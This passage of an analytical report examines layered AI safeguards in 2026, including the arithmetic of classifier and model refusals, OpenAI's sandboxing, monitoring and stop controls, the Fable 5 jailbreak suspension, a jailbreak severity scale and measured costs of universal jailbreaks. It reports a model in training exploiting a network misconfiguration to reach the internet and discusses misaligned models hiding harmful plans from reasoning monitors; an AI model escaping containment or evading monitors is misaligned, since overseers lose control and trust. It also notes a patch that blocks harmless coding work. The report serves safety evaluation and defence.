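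Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports that open-weight models also fared worst in a tracker of how models behave as agents. The gap could come from weaker training, missing outside safeguards or both, and here too it's impossible to tell which from the ranking alone.

Artificial Analysis also distinguishes refusals by the model from refusals by the API, the interface through which software reaches the model. This helps identify which layer acted, but it doesn't show what would happen without that layer. Suppose an API classifier blocks 900 of 1,000 harmful requests, and the model refuses 80 of the remaining 100. The classifier accounts for 92% of all refusals, regardless of how many of the 900 the model would have refused on its own. If the model would have refused 850, removing the classifier would raise the number of harmful requests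 that get through from 20 to 70. If the model would have refused only 100, the number would rise to 820.

To distinguish the two cases, a tester would have to send the same requests with the classifier switched off. The developer can do this, but outsiders usually can't. A useful test would count the requests that both layers stop, that only the classifier stops, that only the model stops, and that get past both. The conditional error rates can be calculated from these counts.

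### OpenAI's four layers

OpenAI claims that its four layers (model alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring) "reduce dependence on any single safeguard". In its November 2026 account, the company also says that it depends more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less sure that a model is aligned. Alignment and controls on the surrounding system become more important when the model gains wider access. At any given stage, protection may therefore depend mostly on fewer than four layers.

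Sandboxing failed twice in 2026. OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face break-in in July that it shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. It now monitors its frontier models in most settings, including every internal deployment that uses tools. In September, a model in training used a flaw in the network's configuration to get limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

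OpenAI has since described three barriers around its research models: sandboxes that limit what a model may do, virtual machines that separate its work from the host computer, and network perimeters that cut the machines off from the internet. These barriers back each other up only where they block the same route. A virtual machine that keeps a model away from the host computer but leaves its network connection open doesn't protect against a hole in the network perimeter. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to break out, which tests the barriers together and could reveal such holes.

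The company also built a "Control Room" that can halt output from research models within 35 seconds of a stop command. IT之家 reports that this control is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on each research project having its own working shutdown. That removes one possible common cause of failure. The Control Room still depends on monitoring, because someone or something has to notice the problem and give the command.

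Monitoring depends on what OpenAI calls "monitorability", which is how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves it out. Alignment and monitoring could therefore fail in the same case, because a misaligned model may keep a harmful plan out of its written reasoning to avoid detection. A monitor that also examines actions might still catch the model when it acts.

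More capable models could make several layers less effective at once. They may be better at finding holes in a sandbox. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has warned that chain-of-thought monitoring may also become less effective as models do more of their computation without writing it out. Miss rates from an older model would then be too low for a newer one, even if OpenAI kept every safeguard unchanged.

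OpenAI's claim is therefore reasonable for faults that affect one layer, such as a classifier outage or a mistaken approval. It is much less convincing for hidden intentions or rapid gains in capability, which could weaken several layers at once. OpenAI seems to recognise how much depends on monitoring. In an essay published on 30 November, it proposed requiring developers to show sufficient safeguards before passing each successive capability threshold. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that OpenAI wants the criteria for the first threshold to focus on whether people can still monitor the models.

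## What outside tests and the Fable 5 suspension showed

Most of the error rates given so far come from the companies that built the safeguards. Outsiders also test the safeguards, and in June 2026 one of their findings led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 three days after releasing it.

### The suspension of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic, they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

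Amazon reportedly shared its findings with the Trump administration. According to the risk-analysis company RANE (2026), the government saw the jailbreak as a national security threat because it gave access to Mythos 5, and the White House was worried about China's access to the model. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised Chinese access in its talks with the company, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in calls with senior officials that the jailbreak was narrow.

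On Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to either model. The order applied both inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. A source familiar with the company told Fortune that it had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5's classifiers couldn't enforce the order because they screen the content of requests and don't check users' nationality.

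On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Under the terms reported in The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Anthropic agreed to search for security risks and fix them, to help write standards for later models, and to tell the government about any malicious activity it found.

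Officials also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

### How much the bypass gave away

Anthropic tested other models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report and says that many less capable models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could also identify them. Every model it tried could also reproduce the exploit demonstration, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

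Opus 4.8 is also Fable 5's fallback for cybersecurity requests, so even if the classifiers had caught Amazon's requests, Opus 4.8 might still have found the same flaws.

Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, reached a similar view after Anthropic showed her the White House's report on the jailbreak. She said Anthropic was not paying her. In the appraisal Willison quotes, she wrote that the prompts worked because they were defensive requests, and that removing the ability they relied on would make the model worse at fixing bugs.

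The comparison with weaker models is good evidence that the results in Amazon's report gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, but it is weaker evidence about what else the same technique could have produced. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its account omits how many other tasks Anthropic tried and how much guidance the weaker models received. Guidance matters because a flaw is much easier to find once a tester knows where to look.

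Anthropic also says that researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards from before and after the suspension and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls. CAISI's assessment and the department's decision are compatible, since strong safeguards can still have a vulnerability, but they show how little agreement there was on how much a single vulnerability should matter.

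### Patching one known gap

Before the models returned, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier that targets the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest Fable 5 may reveal information too vague to help an attacker. The company admits the new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

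The 99% figure applies to one technique, and Anthropic trained the classifier with that technique in mind. Suppose attackers know ten techniques that each work half the time, and a patch cuts the success rate of one to 1%. An attacker who picks a technique at random now succeeds 45.1% of the time instead of 50%, while one who knows about the patch picks from the other nine and still succeeds half the time.

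A patch can also protect against attacks that resemble the one it was made for. To measure this, a developer has to test the new classifier on attacks that were not used to develop it, as Apollo Research did with Claude Code's auto mode. Anthropic has not published results from such a test for the June classifier.

A patch can disrupt work for all users, including the great majority who never tried the technique. Here the disruption was probably large relative to the protection gained, because requests to find flaws in code look so much like ordinary programming. Anthropic described the behaviour as routine defensive work that had slipped through the safety margin. Weaker models offered the same help, so a developer would normally let such requests through. But Anthropic also had to satisfy the government, and getting the whole model back was worth a few more needless blocks.

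Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code on request, which probably includes some of the work that the June classifier blocked.

### A scale for rating jailbreaks

Anthropic concluded from the suspension that developers and governments needed a common way to rate how severe a jailbreak is. Without one, a developer can't easily decide which findings to fix first, and a government has no agreed point at which to step in. In early July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it had worked on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale scores a jailbreak on four axes.

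| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | Existing tools do the same | Produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many different offensive tasks does it work on? | A single vulnerability | Many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort does it take to turn the technique into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
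| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | Needs months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

The scores are then added together:

total = capability gain + breadth + ease of weaponisation + discoverability

The total sets the level, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however easy it is to use.

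Mitchell gives examples from both ends of the scale. Anthropic rates a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks as CJS-4. It rates a basic database attack of the kind found in common tutorials as CJS-0.

Reviewers may raise the level set by the scores but may not lower it. They might raise it because one output is dangerous enough on its own, because no fix is likely soon, or because the jailbreak is worse when combined with another. Adding up the scores can understate the danger in such cases. For example, a jailbreak that reveals one critical flaw in widely used software but works on nothing else scores zero for breadth, so its total may be modest.

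Anthropic doesn't explain why reviewers can't lower a level. The rule probably makes it harder for a company to downplay a finding about its own product, but it protects only partially because a company that does its own scoring can still choose low scores at the start.

In the Log4Shell example, the score depends on the date. If a jailbreak that finds the flaw in December 2021 gets the maximum of 4 for capability gain and an invented score of 1 on each of the other three axes, its total is 7. If the same jailbreak finds the flaw today, the model does the same thing, but the capability gain is zero. The other scores still add up to 3, but they no longer count under the stopping rule, so the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

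On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's bypass would also have a capability gain of zero or close to it. The finding that led to two models being suspended for all users would therefore rank at or near the bottom of the scale. Officials might have scored it differently, arguing that a weaker model that needs more guidance doesn't offer the same capability, or that the technique would have worked on harder targets. With a shared scale, they and Anthropic would have seen where they disagreed, though it would not have settled who was right.

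The CJS scale is a kind of static risk table that sorts jailbreaks instead of uses. It is less complete than the table for cybersecurity requests, because Anthropic has stated a specific response only for the most severe jailbreaks. For those, it promises to start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms the severity. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic still described the scale as an early draft. It doesn't appear to have published a revision, and no government or other company seems to have formally adopted the scale.

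Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the proposal to the scoring of ordinary software vulnerabilities, which took the security industry two decades to learn. It argues that when a security problem will never be fully solved, organisations need a standard measure of severity to decide what to fix first.

### FAR.AI's search for universal jailbreaks

While Amazon's report concerned one weakness in one model, FAR.AI's tests in July 2026 compared the safeguards of four. The nonprofit collected more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques and wrote software to combine them into random and expert-guided attacks. The attacks covered five areas of risk, including biological weapons and cyberattacks.

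*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) defines a universal jailbreak as an attack that succeeds on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one area.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | More than $14,000 |

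The costs assume an attacker who uses FAR.AI's software without expert help, and they seem to follow from the results of the random search. On Grok 4.5, 63 of the 1,000 random attacks worked, so an attacker would need about 16 tries on average, for a total of $58, or a little under $4 per try. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18 worked, so an attacker would need about 56 tries at $5 each. None worked on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the minimum is roughly the cost of all 1,000 tries, at about $14 per try.

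If FAR.AI calculated the costs this way, some of the gap between $58 and $14,000 comes from the higher price of each try rather than from safeguards. But even if every try cost the same, a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 would be about 60 times as expensive to find as one for Grok 4.5.

FAR.AI also tested some older models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), its technical report, found no universal jailbreaks for Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. The Opus 4.8 result is reassuring because Fable 5 falls back to that model.

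With expert guidance, FAR.AI found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on xAI's Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In each of the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more. xAI seems to have made the newer model safer in biology but not in the other areas.

### A floor and no ceiling

FAR.AI spent about $14,000 on an unsuccessful search, so an attacker using the same method would probably have to spend at least that much. A failed search doesn't establish a maximum cost, because the next try might work, or no combination in the collection might ever work, however much the attacker spent.

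Even the minimum is approximate. If three in every 1,000 random attacks worked on Fable 5, an attacker would need about 333 tries on average, costing roughly $4,700, but a search of 1,000 would still find none about 5% of the time. If one in 1,000 worked, the search would find none 37% of the time.

The minimum also applies only to this kind of search. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, says the test was deliberately not the hardest possible, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*. FAR.AI left out attacks in which someone studies each refusal and adjusts the next attempt. A skilled person doing this might find a jailbreak for much less than $14,000.

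Earlier experience suggests that persistent experts often manage to jailbreak models. Davies reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that his team had found universal jailbreaks in every frontier model it had tested, although newer safeguards took much more effort to beat. He described work on GPT-5 as recent, so the talk probably predates Fable 5. Anthropic said in June 2026 that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but that it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

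FAR.AI's definition also leaves out partial failures. An attack that succeeds on 70% of the requests in an area doesn't count as universal, though it could be very useful to someone who needs only one of those answers. On the other hand, FAR.AI checked whether safeguards failed, not whether the answers would have helped a real attacker, so some of the 448 jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 may have produced little useful information.

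A model can also resist jailbreaks and still answer risky questions that nobody has disguised. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the model refused only 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refuse over 90%. It answered 99% of the safe prompts correctly. SecureBio tested the model before release with its own prompts, so the result doesn't contradict FAR.AI's. The model may have answered some of the high-risk prompts because OpenAI's categories allow questions that SecureBio considers high-risk. In that case the safeguards worked as designed, and a search for jailbreaks would never reveal the disagreement.

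### The weakest provider

If the four models FAR.AI tested could all give the same dangerous help, an attacker could choose the cheapest to break, Grok 4.5, which costs $58. Making Fable 5 ten times harder to break wouldn't change that minimum cost. It would rise only if xAI made Grok 4.5 harder to break, and then only to $278, the cost of breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro.

A universal jailbreak also has to be found only once, because whoever finds it can use it repeatedly or post it online for others to use.

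This argument applies only to help that the poorly guarded models can give. FAR.AI measured how easily each model's safeguards failed but didn't test the models' knowledge, so its results can't show how much dangerous help was available for $58.

Weak safeguards at one company could also lower the severity ratings of jailbreaks at another. FAR.AI estimates that a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks on Grok 4.5 costs $24 to find. If reviewers counted a jailbroken Grok 4.5 among the tools that attackers already have, any flaw it could find would no longer count as a capability gain for someone who jailbroke Fable 5. More jailbreaks of Fable 5 would then be rated CJS-0, even though attackers had more help available. Each rating would correctly measure what that one jailbreak added, but together the ratings would understate the danger.

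FAR.AI proposes a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which lists attacks that every frontier model should withstand. It includes only attacks that some developers already defend against. FAR.AI suggests governments could require the standard when buying AI services. This would make attacks harder at the weakest provider, where it matters most. But a developer could pass by patching the listed attacks one at a time, and those patches would have the same limits as any other. FAR.AI has kept some attacks out of the public version and plans to revise the standard as attacks change.

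### Safeguards under sustained pressure

In December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of models' safety test results. Its results showed that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, iAfrica reports.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attempt gets past these safeguards. The last column below extends this to 20 attempts, assuming each has the same independent chance of success.

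| Model | Chemical: one attempt | Biological: one attempt | Biological: at least one success in 20 attempts (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 44% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 49% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 72% |

Real attempts are not independent. A model that firmly refuses a question may refuse it all 20 times, which would make the true figures lower. An attacker who learns from each refusal may succeed more often than the calculation suggests.

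The technology company Cisco tested how well 15 models resisted attacks in single prompts and in longer conversations, though not specifically on weapons questions. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that attacks on Gemini 3 Pro succeeded about 18% of the time with a single prompt and 73% over a conversation. For Anthropic's models, the success rate rose from a few per cent to between 11% and 16%. Amazon's three Nova models became harder to break in longer conversations, so the effect is common but not universal. A model's settings can matter as much as the length of the conversation. Turning on reasoning roughly halved the 88% success rate of attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast.

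Gray Swan also runs public contests, and its November contest suggests that success depends heavily on who is attacking. Over 12 days, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, and 2.8% of the messages got past a safeguard. If every message had an independent 2.8% chance, someone who sent 100 would have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. The average participant sent more than 1,200, yet only 1,179 people, about a quarter, ever succeeded, with an average of 133 successes each. Many of the others may have given up after a few messages.

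An average success rate therefore probably overstates the danger from a casual user and understates the danger from a skilled one. Contestants were also allowed to keep trying, whereas a developer might close a real attacker's account.
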